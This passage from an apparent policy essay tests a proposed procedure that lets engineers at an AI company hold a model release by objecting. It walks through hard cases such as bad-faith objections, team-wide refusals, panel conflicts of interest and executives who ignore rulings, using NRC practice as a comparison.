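### Testing it against difficult cases

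**Bad-faith objections.** An employee with a grudge could use the hold to delay a release. The NRC has little trouble with overuse. Its staff invoke the formal dissent processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. But NRC staff can't stop anything by filing an opinion, so they have less reason to abuse the process.

Suppose staff at an AI company file 20 baseless objections a year, never two at once. If the screening officer rejects 16 of them after one day and the panel rejects the other four on day 6, the holds total 40 days. Without screening, they would total 120. Even 40 days is a lot, though an objection filed well before a release is due may not delay it. The company could reduce the total further by refusing to hear the same objection twice without significant new information, as the NRC does.

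The panel should judge the objection without considering the engineer's motives. If she has named a required test that is unfinished, the release is in breach even if she objected to annoy her manager. Discipline should require proof that she knowingly gave false facts. OpenAI similarly withdraws protection from people who raise concerns they know to be false.

In version 1, one valid objection is enough to hold the release, so it makes little difference whether one person or the whole team objects. This is the procedure's main advantage over relying on each replacement to refuse in turn.

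If a whole team objects in version 2, the company has met its framework's requirements but can't find anyone to recommend the release. The executive who wants it could make the recommendation in his own name, after sending every recorded concern to the board. The board should take a unanimous objection seriously, but objections from ten engineers who have read the same alarming report aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. An outside reviewer could check whether the engineers know something the executives don't.

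In version 3, a whole team might refuse to write the hazardous material. The company could then hire an outside laboratory or show that a harmless substitute works as well. If it can do neither, the model can't move to its next stage. A lack of volunteers should not excuse the company from the test. Otherwise, a manager who wanted to avoid an inconvenient result could assign the test to people he knew would refuse it.

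The person who decides on an engineer's objection may want the release to go ahead. At the NRC, the head of an office may have to judge a complaint about that office's own decision. To reduce this conflict of interest, the illustration gives the company only one of the panel's three seats. Suppose the engineer is right and her nominee always supports her, while each company appointee has an 80% chance of wrongly siding with the company. If the company appointed the other two members and they decided independently, she would lose 64% of the time. Replacing one of them with an outside chair who had a 20% chance of making the same mistake would reduce that to 16%. The improvement depends on the chair's independence, so the company shouldn't choose the chair, set the chair's pay or be able to block a reappointment.

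An executive could also delete the test from the framework during the dispute, so the panel should apply the version in force when the engineer objected. The hold should continue until the panel has the test records, because if it ended automatically on day 6, the company could win by withholding them.

The procedure gives much less protection against an executive who follows every rule but makes a reckless judgement. Once the test is finished, the panel cannot rule that the results are too alarming for a release unless the framework sets a limit. The board could overrule the executive, but it may want the release as much as he does.

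He could also ignore the panel and order the release. No internal procedure can physically stop him if he controls the computers, but he would be acting against a written ruling, with his name on the order. The engineer could give that ruling to a regulator, and the professional body could discipline him if he was on its register.
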